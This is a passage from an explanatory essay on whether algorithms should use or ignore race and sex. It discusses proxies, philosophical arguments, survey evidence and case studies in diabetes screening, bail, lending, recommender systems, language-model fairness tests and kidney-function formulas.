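The researchers tested these methods in 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients and a $5,000 budget. Each client could be assigned a ride, a public transport voucher or no help. Both versions achieved more than random assignment during the learning period, and at any given point they had found better policies. Random assignment throughout could lead to a nearly ideal policy, but clients fared worse during the experiment. Stopping random assignment early reduced their losses but produced worse policies.

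A penalty for unequal spending need not require more data, because the office can calculate what a policy will spend on each group without knowing whether the rides work. In the simulations, a mild penalty reduced the disparity but did not remove it. With the penalty, the upper confidence bound method spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the overall average of $5, compared with $3.36 less without it.

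A real programme would be harder to run. Clients may accept a ride days or weeks before their court date, so the algorithm would have to make many decisions before the results of earlier ones were available. The researchers suggest using early signs, such as whether a client confirms the appointment, but this could introduce label bias if some groups confirm less often but still appear in court just as often.

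The rides might also do much less than the study assumes. *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run with public defenders in Seattle. The most generous version gave people two to three months of free public transport, but the researchers found little evidence that the subsidies reduced missed court dates. The trial had 468 participants, according to the research centre J-PAL, which is probably too few to rule out a modest benefit. A car to the courthouse may also help more than a bus pass. But if many people miss court for reasons other than transport, equal spending would reduce appearances by less than the survey respondents were told, and some of them might have chosen differently.

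## Why keep race out of an algorithm?

Blinding restricts the information used to make each decision, whereas parity rules and spending penalties restrict how an algorithm's decisions fall across groups. Some reasons for blinding would apply even if it left people worse off. Others are predictions that using race will do harm, and evidence could prove those wrong.

### Three strengths of blinding

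The simplest form of blinding removes race from the model's inputs. A stricter form also removes *stand-ins* (often called proxies), inputs that reveal race indirectly. The strictest form tries to remove race's influence on the scores, no matter which inputs it comes through.

Removing race alone may achieve little. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues point out in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) that lenders who omit race can still use postcodes, employment history and spending patterns, which often reveal it.

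Suppose a company trains a hiring model on the decisions of a biased manager, who hired 60% of White applicants and 30% of equally qualified Black applicants. The two groups are the same size. Nine in ten White applicants live in the north of the city, and nine in ten Black applicants live in the south. A model that uses race gives White applicants a score of 60% and Black applicants 30%. If the company removes race but keeps neighbourhood, the model gives northerners 57% and southerners 33%, matching the rates at which the manager hired them. White applicants then score 54.6% on average and Black applicants 35.4%, so removing race cuts the gap only from 30 points to about 19. Adding more inputs that help predict race would bring the gap back towards 30.

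*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* describes a test of this problem on Facebook's advertising system. Advertisers could upload a list of people and have Facebook find similar users. To reduce discrimination, Facebook introduced a version of the tool that did not use demographic features. The researchers uploaded lists skewed by gender, age, race or political views, and both versions produced audiences with the same kinds of skew.

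The company in the example could also drop neighbourhood, which has nothing to do with ability. Other stand-ins for race are harder to give up. A borrower's employment history correlates with race, but it also helps predict whether they can repay. Since most facts about people correlate with race at least slightly, a lender that removed every stand-in would have little left to use.

To keep the useful inputs and remove the influence of race, the company could train the model with race included, then enter the same race for everybody when it scores new applicants. In the example, race explains all of the manager's bias, so the model gives neighbourhood no weight and everyone scores 45%. But the company needs to know the race of past applicants to do this, so this strictest form of blinding conflicts with the simplest form, which leaves race out of the data. European data protection law also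 restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, as Wang, Yin and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). Counterfactual fairness goes further and also tries to undo the effects of race on people's schooling and test scores.

### Treating people as individuals

A common objection to using race is that it fails to treat people as individuals. A defendant is entitled to a decision about her own case, and a tool that uses her race makes her freedom depend partly on what other people of that race have done.

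Every prediction generalises from other people. A tool that uses age predicts what a 25-year-old will do from what other 25-year-olds did, and one that uses only prior arrests relies on what other people with the same number of arrests did. If using race is wrong because it generalises, then all statistical prediction is wrong, and so is most human judgement.

Philosophers have responded by looking for a narrower duty. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A bank that rejected a borrower because of her race and ignored her excellent credit history would violate this duty. A bank might be able to consider her race along with her full history without violating it, and discarding relevant information about race might itself be a violation. This duty supports collecting more data about people,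 which is almost the opposite of blinding an algorithm to race.

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that we can generalise about people and still fulfil this duty if we respect their individuality. He explains in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that this means taking due account of what people's self-defining choices reveal about them. A court therefore has a reason to treat a criminal record differently from race, because people's choices lead to a record. But Eidelson also argues that respect can require racial inferences.

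*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) gives an example of how that could happen. Suppose police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let White men go. Three arrests are then weaker evidence of a Black man's choices than of a White man's, and a tool that ignores race will misread his record. On Eidelson's account, the duty to treat people as individuals limits how much weight race may have compared with a person's own choices, but does not justify removing race from every model.

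### Paying for a trait nobody chose

Another argument appeals to *luck egalitarianism*, the view that people should bear the consequences of their choices but should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Nobody chooses their race, so a defendant who stays in jail because race raised her score is worse off because of something she could not control. The same is true if her neighbourhood raises her score only because it reveals her race. The argument therefore supports removing both race as an input and its influence through other inputs.

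The argument also counts against many inputs other than race. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asks whether a defendant's parents were ever arrested. Medicine relies heavily on age and inherited disease, which nobody chooses either. A defender can reply that screening older people for cancer benefits them, and that the objection applies only to imposing burdens.

However, withholding a benefit can also harm people. A diabetes model without race underestimates the risk of Asian patients, so some of them will miss a useful test, and they did not choose their race either. Anyone who defends leaving race out must then argue that counting someone's race against them is worse than failing to count it in their favour. Many deontologists accept distinctions of this kind, but a consequentialist would ask only how much each patient loses.

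The philosopher Sophia Moreau offers an explanation of why race matters more than most unchosen traits. People have an interest in *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide how to live without always having to consider how traits such as their race will count against them. Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* argues that we have a right to this freedom in some circumstances, and that both direct and indirect discrimination can take it away. A Black applicant who knows that his postcode will sink his loan application has to plan around his race almost as much as if the bank had asked for it. This is a good reason to object to many race-aware systems, but also a reason to object to some race-blind ones.

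### The belief that races differ by nature

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts has long argued that race is a political category that medicine mistakes for a biological one. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones raised a related concern about race-adjusted medical formulas in 2020. If a hospital's software has a field for a patient's race next to those for age and weight, doctors and patients may conclude that race is biological too.

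One version of this argument is that sorting patients by race in an official system endorses a false and insulting idea, which is wrong even if nobody's health or beliefs change. But the meaning of an input depends on its context. If a clinic explains that it records race because Asian patients are missing out on diabetes tests, and that race stands in for causes it cannot yet measure, it is hard to see what is insulting about the practice.

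The other version is a prediction that using race will spread the belief, and that the belief will harm people. Researchers could test this by teaching some medical students a race-aware formula and others a race-blind one, then comparing their beliefs and how they treat patients. Even a modest increase in stigma could outweigh the benefit of including race if doing so improves decisions for very few patients. In an interview published by Harvard Kennedy School about breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, Sharad Goel says that race improves predictions but that its marginal value in practice is often pretty small.

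People who defend blinding because of harms like these are making a consequentialist argument, even if they describe the use of race as wrong.

### A crude and unstable category

Racial labels are also poor measurements. *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software described by Wang, Yin and colleagues, classified people by skin type because racial labels change over time and between places, and people within one category can look very different. In medicine, race may stand in for diet, income, pollution or ancestry. A model that uses race cannot show which of these matters for a given patient, and its users may stop looking for the real cause.

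A crude input can still be better than none. Suppose a racial group makes up a fifth of the population. Half of its members have a 3% risk of diabetes, and everyone else, inside or outside the group, has a 1% risk. Screening is worthwhile above a 1.5% risk.

- A model without race gives everyone a risk of 1.2%, so the clinic screens nobody.
- A model with race gives the group a risk of 2%, so the clinic screens all of its members. By the p − c formula, the average gain per member is 0.02 − 0.015, or 0.005 of the value of a diagnosis.
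- A model that could measure the real cause would select only the half with a 3% risk. The average gain per member would be half of 0.03 − 0.015, or 0.0075.

Using race achieves two-thirds of the possible benefit here, even though the resulting prediction is wrong for every individual in the group. Race is a crude predictor, which is a reason to replace it with something better, but that may not be possible yet. In the Harvard interview, Madison Coots describes looking for an accurate diabetes model that used social conditions, family history and biomarkers instead of race, and says "it was really hard to do that."

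A defender of blinding might answer that researchers would try harder to find a better input if they could not use race. That is plausible, but patients would be worse off until researchers found one. A health system could instead allow race for a few years and require researchers to show at each review that they still have no better input.

### A rule that is easy to check

An inspector needs no data on results to check whether an algorithm is blinded to race, as Card and Smith observed. Checking whether a race-aware model helps people requires such data and a judgement about which results matter. A ban also gives officials less room to disguise prejudice as prediction. Officials who can use race whenever they expect good results may be wrong about those results or lying about them. Nyarko and colleagues recall that in the 1940s the US Supreme Court upheld curfews and forced relocation for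 Japanese Americans, which the government had defended as protection against sabotage and espionage.

Openly excluding race from an algorithm may also win trust. Job applicants view automated screening as fairer when they learn that it is blind to race or gender, according to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*.

The main objection is that the ban is easy to evade. A company that wants to avoid Black applicants can select by neighbourhood, and an inspector who reads the list of inputs will find nothing wrong. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describe this check as the easiest to do and "the hardest to defend". Banning stand-ins for race would close the loophole, but compliance would no longer be easy to check, because an inspector would have to measure how strongly each input correlates with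 race. That requires data on race, so a ban on collecting it would make this kind of discrimination harder to detect.

Nyarko and colleagues suggest a compromise in which algorithms are race-blind by default and any exception must meet a high standard of evidence. Policymakers would build one model with race and one without, and adopt the model with race only if it helped the protected group more or harmed it less. This keeps much of the protection against abuse while allowing race where the case for it is strong. It is still weaker than a ban, because someone has to decide what counts as a benefit and whether to believe the estimates.

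### Which inputs do people consider fair?

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, asked 100 American online workers which facts a court could fairly use to predict reoffending. They then asked whether each fact would be fair to use if it made the predictions more accurate, and if it made Black people more likely than White people to be rated high risk. The table gives the share who answered "fair" for some of the nine facts.

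| Input | With no further information | If it improves accuracy | If it raises Black people's risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Support for using race doubled when it made the algorithm more accurate, and a narrow majority supported using gender under the same condition. Many respondents therefore did not treat excluding these traits as an absolute rule, though most still opposed using race even when it improved accuracy. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a larger survey by the same researchers, found that very conservative respondents rated the inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did. Learning that an input increased racial disparities also reduced support more among liberals than among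 conservatives.

The researchers score a model's "process fairness" as the share of people who accept all its inputs. In the 2016 study, the most accurate model made correct predictions 68% of the time, but only 12% of respondents accepted all its inputs. A model that used only prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% accepted it. Models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for White and non-White defendants, because the inputs people accepted happened to correlate only weakly with race. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other data. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) criticises the score more broadly because it depends only on the inputs and ignores how the model uses them.

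People also object to inputs other than race. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire, none of which was a protected attribute. Of the 196 online workers surveyed, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges in bail decisions. But 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour, 67% objected to the criminal history of family and friends, and 64% to the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood. When respondents to a pilot survey explained their ratings, they mentioned relevance most often, in 74% of answers.

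The researchers also asked people to rate each input on eight properties, such as whether it is reliable, whether a person can change it by choice and whether it causes crime. A single statistical model could use these ratings to predict with 88% accuracy whether someone would call an input fair. The researchers conclude that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mostly about the facts, especially about cause and effect. If so, better evidence could settle many disputes about inputs. But some people may first decide that an input is unfair and then rate it as irrelevant or unreliable to match, in which case new evidence would change fewer minds.

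### Is the preference for blinding a matter of principle?

Most people like algorithms that ignore group membership. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on hiring and bail with 1,193 Americans. Participants of all political views approved of an algorithm that treated similar people alike regardless of group, and disapproved of one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. Liberals supported it more than conservatives did in hiring, and non-White participants rated it more highly than White participants did in bail. Telling participants about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail did not significantly change their ratings.

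Information about the effects of blinding changed preferences much more in the experiments by Nyarko and colleagues. Without that information, 90% of respondents preferred a race-blind tool for pretrial decisions to one that used race, and 65% preferred a gender-blind tool. Other respondents first read a short passage about police arresting Black men for minor offences, which explained that a race-blind tool could overestimate Black defendants' risk. Their average preference on the use of race was close to neutral. Only about 60 people in the main sample read this passage, but the researchers found similar shifts among computer scientists and lawyers.

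Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blinding as a way to protect disadvantaged groups. But the passage might have persuaded people for other reasons. It argued that a race-blind tool misjudges Black defendants, which is a complaint about accuracy and fair treatment as well as results. Many respondents who explained why they preferred the race-aware tool mentioned better predictions, and almost none mentioned releasing more Black defendants.

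Other respondents saw only the results. Their support for the race-aware tool rose with the share of Black defendants it would release, but it never reached the level seen after the passage. In the most favourable case, the race-aware tool would release 70% of Black defendants and 30% of White defendants, while the race-blind tool would release half of each group. Some respondents may have rejected the race-aware tool because it created a large new disparity.

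Respondents who learned that using race would lead to *fewer* releases of Black defendants gave almost the same answers as those who had no information about results. This is the clearest evidence that results matter, and it suggests that most people already assume that using race would hurt Black defendants. Whether using race would hurt them depends on the tool and the data.

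## How does leaving race or sex out of a model change its errors?

A model that leaves out race usually scores some groups too high and others too low, and we can predict which with simple arithmetic. Whether a group gains or loses depends on what a high score leads to, such as a useful medical test or a refused loan.

### A blind score is an average

A race-blind model cannot distinguish two people who match on every other input, so it gives them the same score. If the model fits its data well, that score is an average of the groups' risks, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the people with those inputs:

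s(x) = Σ P(g | x) · r_g(x).

Here x stands for the model's inputs, r_g(x) is the risk for people in group g with those inputs, and P(g | x) is the share of people with those inputs who belong to group g.

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 patients of the same age and body mass index. Half are in group A, with a 0.8% risk of diabetes, and half are in group B, with a 1.8% risk. A model that leaves out group membership gives all of them a score of 1.3%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the clinic screens nobody, which is the right decision for group A. But each patient in group B misses a test worth 0.003 of the value of a diagnosis (0.018 − 0.015). Across group B, the total loss is equivalent to three diagnoses, and about 18 people with diabetes go untested.

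If group B made up 80% of these patients, the blind score would be 1.6% and the clinic would screen everyone. That would be the right decision for group B, but patients in group A would take a test that leaves them 0.007 worse off on average. The clinic starts screening everyone when group B's share passes 70%.

With two groups, the error in a group's score is the difference between the groups' risks multiplied by the *other* group's share of the patients, so the smaller group gets the larger error. If only a tenth of the patients belonged to group B, their score would be 0.9%, half their true risk.

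Many of these errors do no harm, because a wrong score changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the score and the true risk. If the two groups had risks of 5% and 6%, a blind score of 5.5% would be wrong for everybody, but a clinic with a threshold below 5% would still screen them all.

Other inputs can partly replace race. Suppose nine in ten patients in one neighbourhood belong to group B, and nine in ten in another belong to group A. A model that uses neighbourhood scores patients in the first at 1.7% and patients in the second at 0.9%, and most patients get the right decision. Neighbourhood let the model reproduce the manager's prejudice in the earlier hiring example, but here the same arithmetic recovers a real difference in risk. A clinic that removed neighbourhood because it stands in for race would lose that difference again.

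Averaging across groups can also reduce an error. Suppose two groups of equal size commit crimes at the same rate, but police watch one more closely and arrest 30% of its members, compared with 20% of the other's. A model trained on arrests would score the groups at 30% and 20% if it used race, but would give everyone 25% if it didn't. The blind model at least gives the same score to people who are equally likely to commit crimes. The case against blinding therefore depends on whether the difference in arrests reflects a real difference in crime.

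Using race cannot make either group worse off on average if the difference is real, the clinic can estimate it accurately, and the threshold reflects the harms and benefits to the patients themselves. The clinic then makes the best choice for each group instead of one compromise for both. But a small group may have too few cases for an accurate estimate, and a bank's threshold reflects what a default costs the bank.

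### Diabetes scores without race

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared a blind model with a race-aware one, using the national health survey described earlier. The blind model, which used only age and body mass index, underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients, while the race-aware model did neither.

Two imaginary patients illustrate the errors. The first is a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The blind model estimates a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% threshold, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. The second is a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, whose blind score is 1.9%. Only 1.3% of patients like this have diabetes, so the clinic would order a test that does more harm than good on average.

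Across the sample, blinding denies a test to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from one. It also gives tests to about 9% of White patients who could expect to be better off without them. Equal screening rates, by comparison, take a useful test away from about 8% of Asian patients, all with risks between 1.5% and 2.5%. That range contains too few patients to make up 14%, so some of those the blind model misses must have a risk above 2.5%. In this example, ignoring race harms Asian patients more than a parity rule does.

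The "true" risks in this comparison are also averages, because race is only a crude stand-in for diet, family history and other facts that neither model includes.

### Reoffending scores without sex

Leaving out race or sex can also make scores too high for the group the omission is meant to protect. In many American jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and patterns of drug use. A model that leaves out sex gives these men and women the same score, based on their average risk. Because most defendants are men, that average is close to men's risk and well above women's.

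Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that COMPAS scores in Broward County, which do not take sex into account, overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among defendants who scored 7 out of 10, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore jail women who scored 7 while releasing men who scored 6 and were more likely to reoffend. With separate estimates for each sex, the county could detain fewer people, especially women, without increasing crime.

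Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that a court that ignores this information practises *taste-based discrimination* against women. The economist Gary Becker used the term for decision-makers who sacrifice their own goals to avoid dealing with a group. His definition includes those who do so out of ignorance, so the label does not imply that the court dislikes women. Someone who thinks discrimination is about motives or respect could accept all the figures and still reject the label.

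Some judges already mentally discount women's risk scores. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016 after a defendant, Loomis, challenged it. The court reasoned that accuracy benefits "the justice system including defendants". A man whose score rises under a sex-specific tool and a woman whose score rises under one that ignores sex could both object that they didn't choose their sex.

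The accuracy lost by leaving out race or sex depends on the trait as well as the setting, since including race did not improve the accuracy of the Broward County model of violent crime described earlier.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out an inconsistency in the common advice to both leave protected attributes out of a model and train it on data that represent every group. If sex added no predictive information beyond the model's other inputs, a developer with enough data could train it on men alone and it would work equally well for women. Representative data matter most when the relationship between inputs and risk differs between groups, which is also when leaving group membership out of the model causes errors.

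### Recommending for the average user

Online recommendations are a clear example of how averaging across groups can lower welfare. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, study a platform that tries to recommend items users like, sees users one after another and learns from their ratings. They prove that if the best list of items for the whole population is not the best list for at least one group, a group-blind platform loses a fixed amount of welfare per user, on average, however long it learns.

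In a simple version of their example, two-thirds of users like only one book and one-third like only another. A blind platform that can recommend one book does best by always choosing the majority's favourite. This pleases two-thirds of users, while a platform with data on each user's group could please everyone. The blind platform disappoints about 1,000 of its first 3,000 users and about a million of its first 3 million, all of them from the minority. More data cannot help, because the platform's estimate of what the average user wants is already exact.

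This proof uses "blind" in an unusually strong sense, meaning that the platform ignores all information about the current user, including anything the user has read or rated before. A real bookseller that removed race from its data would still have a customer's purchases, and could learn from them that the customer prefers the minority's favourite. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate how much harm removing a single protected attribute would do.

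Ling and Ziani also show that using group information can make learning slow, because people belong to several groups at once and eight groups can produce up to 256 combinations. Learning separately about each combination eventually works, but it takes a long time for rare ones. In simulations based on Goodreads book clubs, where the researchers assumed that a user's tastes were the average of their clubs' tastes, one method of sharing data between combinations consistently learned faster. In simulations based on real ratings from BoardGameGeek, separate learning often did as well or better, because people in a combination of groups could have quite different tastes from each group as a whole.

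### Language models that ignore relevant differences

A system that is told about groups can still ignore the differences between them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of questions used to test language models for fairness. A model that ignored group membership entirely would do well on 32 of them. The researchers argue that such tests confuse prejudice with recognising differences that matter.

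They wrote eight new tests of 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question describes a clothing store that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which the store may refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. Four of the tests concern facts like this, and the other four depend on values, such as whether a costume contest is a good reason for someone who isn't Native American to wear a war bonnet.

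Each model gets two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* is the number of correct answers in the first half, divided by that number plus the number of questions in the second half where the model wrongly distinguishes between groups. A model that answers 600 of the first 1,000 questions correctly and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the second 1,000 scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 (600 out of 800) on contextual awareness. Random guessing would give a third on both.

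Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that were more capable overall had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model would correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but say that neither sex was once it was told to be fair. When asked to pay more attention to differences, models recognised more real ones but also drew more distinctions where there should have been none.

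The results for those models may not apply to current ones, and multiple-choice answers do not show whether anyone was worse off. Readers may dispute some of the value-based answers, one of which favours greater efforts to recruit Black management analysts. The factual tests are more persuasive, because a wrong answer about employment law or asylum could mislead someone who relies on it. They also show that even when a system is told to be unbiased, someone still has to decide which differences it should take into account.

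### Keeping the predictor and changing the threshold

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a decision-maker who cares about equity should use the most accurate predictions available, including those based on race. They argue that a decision-maker who wants to favour a disadvantaged group should then set a different threshold for each group if necessary, rather than alter the model.

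Suppose a college has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group have high test scores but ordinary grades, and the rest have high grades but ordinary test scores. Test scores predict graduation better in group A, and grades predict it better in group B.

| Applicants | Chance of graduating, group A | Chance of graduating, group B | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test scores | 80% | 50% | 77% |
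| High grades | 60% | 70% | 61% |

If a college uses the blind score to choose 50 students from group B, it admits those with high test scores, and about 25 of them graduate. If it uses the race-aware score, it admits those with high grades, and about 35 graduate. The class is equally diverse either way. The blind model fails here because it ranks group B's applicants in the wrong order, and changing the threshold can't correct the order.

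Kleinberg and colleagues report that in real college admissions data, including race can increase both equity and efficiency. The size of the gain depends on how much the relationship between the inputs and the outcome differs between groups. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a report from the company that sells the ACT admissions test, Sanchez (2025) concludes that leaving out race and ethnicity introduces no notable bias and may improve fairness. The company has an interest in showing that its test works well without race, but the two findings are compatible. If the same test score and grades predict similar results in every group, a model that omits race will be about right on average for each group.

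*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to biased data. Suppose an employer trains a model on performance reviews in which managers scored women ten points lower than equally productive men. The employer can keep the model and set the women's threshold ten points lower. The reviews still help rank women against each other, so discarding them would waste information. A model that leaves out sex makes the correction harder, because it spreads the managers' bias across inputs that correlate with sex, such as career breaks.

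This solution works only if the employer knows how large the bias in the label is. It is also more complicated if managers were harsher on some women than on others, because a single lower threshold would help some too much and others too little. In the care management case, the health systems using the algorithm did not correct the bias until researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

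The decision-maker may also be prejudiced. Rambachan and colleagues consider a regulator who oversees many firms, some of them prejudiced, and cannot tell which. Each extra input helps unprejudiced firms predict productivity, but it may help prejudiced firms screen out the disadvantaged group. If the regulator cannot inspect the firms' methods, the best rules resemble existing discrimination law, which bans the use of group membership and tests for unequal effects. This is a consequentialist argument *for* blinding, based on what regulators can find out.

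The conclusion changes if firms have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see which inputs predict productivity and require prejudiced firms to use the same rule as honest ones. In the model, the best policy under full disclosure allows any predictive input, and discrimination falls to zero.

However, the model assumes that applicants from both groups are equally productive on average if they match on all other observed characteristics, so knowing race or sex does not improve a firm's predictions once it uses those characteristics. The result supports allowing inputs such as neighbourhood when they predict productivity, but it does not settle cases like diabetes, where risk differs between groups even among patients who match on the other inputs. The model also assumes that the regulator's only goal is to prevent discrimination, and that the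 firms compared face the same relationship between applicants' characteristics and productivity.

### Favouring a group without using its name

A decision-maker who wants equal results but is not allowed to use race or sex when deciding can still adjust the weights on other inputs. *Disparate learning processes*, as Lipton and co-authors call them, do this automatically. They use group membership to train the model and not to score new people, so that decisions are formally blind but approval rates are about equal across groups.

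*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of admissions in computer science, where historically more women have chosen human-computer interaction and more men have chosen machine learning. A model that doesn't take sex as an input can raise women's admission rate by favouring applicants to human-computer interaction, but this penalises women who want to study machine learning.

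Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men apply in human-computer interaction, and women's average score is ten points lower than men's. A bonus of b points for applicants in that field raises women's average by 0.6b and men's by 0.2b, so b must be 25 to close the gap. Men in human-computer interaction then get the bonus, but women in machine learning don't. Giving every woman ten points would also close the gap, without changing the order of applicants within either sex.

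The blind method favours women as a group, as the open bonus does, but it chooses which women to help by how typical their interests are of women. If the aim is to help women, it is hard to see why a woman in machine learning should get less help than a man in human-computer interaction. Over time the method could also discourage women from entering machine learning, so *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that such methods risk amplifying the injustices they are meant to address. The main advantage of these methods is legal or political.

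### When the blind model's error favours Black borrowers

In lending, blinding can help disadvantaged groups, whereas in the examples so far it seemed to hurt them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or sex. Three of the four researchers also worked on the diabetes study.

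The study covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and a lower return suggests that a group is getting favourable terms. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

This lender aimed to earn more from riskier groups, which included Black borrowers and men, so the gaps do not seem to come from accepting lower returns on safer customers. Differences in how people shop for loans do not seem to explain the gaps either, because the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

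The likely cause is the averaging mechanism. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a blind model from the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's actual prices fit this explanation, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The researchers suggest that people with the same income and credit history may differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month.

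Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. The table shows how the lender's decisions would change.

| Group | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 3 points lower | 0.8 points higher |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | 1 point higher | Little change |
| Men | 0.5 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| Women | 1.5 points higher | Little change |

The model's AUC barely rose, from 0.665 to 0.667. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that race and sex hardly mattered, even though using them would change who gets a loan.

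The figures come from one platform, and the researchers had to infer borrowers' race from names and addresses, which may understate the differences. But they cite other research that found that credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, so the direction of the error is probably not unique to this lender.

These results seriously weaken the general claim that race-aware models help the disadvantaged. Asian patients gain from the race-aware diabetes model because their blind scores are too low and a higher score brings help. Women gain in court and in lending because their blind scores are too high and a high score brings a burden. Black borrowers do better under the less accurate blind model because it scores them too low, and with a higher score they would pay more or be denied a loan.

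How much they would lose is less certain. Someone who borrows $10,000 over three years at 20% would pay about $4 a month more if the rate rose by 0.8 points, and most of that would go to the lender as profit. The applicants who would no longer get a loan might lose much more, or might avoid a default. The audit did not measure what happened to borrowers' lives.

Coots and colleagues present the case as a conflict between two ideas of fairness: ignoring race and sex, and charging equally creditworthy people similar prices. A consequentialist need not accept either as the final standard. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off might welcome cheaper credit for Black borrowers even though their risk doesn't justify it. But leaving out race and sex is a haphazard way to provide it, because this also gives men better terms than women and helps Black borrowers according to how much the model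 underestimates their risk rather than how much they need the money.

Kleinberg and colleagues would advise using the accurate model and then applying a more generous threshold to Black applicants. The lender could approve as many of them as before while choosing those most likely to repay. A public lender that wanted to maintain that number might do this if the law allowed it. A private lender that wants profit would use the better predictions to raise prices and refuse more loans, though current American law forbids it to use race to do either. If nobody will change the threshold, Black applicants have good reason to prefer the blind model.

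## What has removing race from medical formulas done to patients?

Medicine has the most practical experience of blinding, because many of its standard formulas used to include race and several no longer do. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Some of the old formulas made Black patients look healthier than other patients with the same test results, and some made them look sicker. Removing race therefore brings Black patients more care in some cases and less in others.

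### Kidney function and the transplant queue

Doctors use the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood to estimate how well the kidneys work. The result, called the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), is roughly the number of millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, so a low number means weak kidneys.

From 1999, the standard American formula for estimating kidney function (eGFR) gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Studies in the 1990s had found more creatinine in Black participants' blood, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls that explanation a misconception and a stereotype. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that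 some of the studies included few Black patients.

*Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that the race adjustment raised Black patients' eGFR results by about 16% to 21%. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a non-Black patient have identical blood tests, and the formula gives the non-Black patient an eGFR of 18. With a 16% increase, the Black patient gets about 21 and cannot start waiting. If both patients lose 2 units of kidney function a year, the Black patient reaches the cut-off about 1.4 years later.

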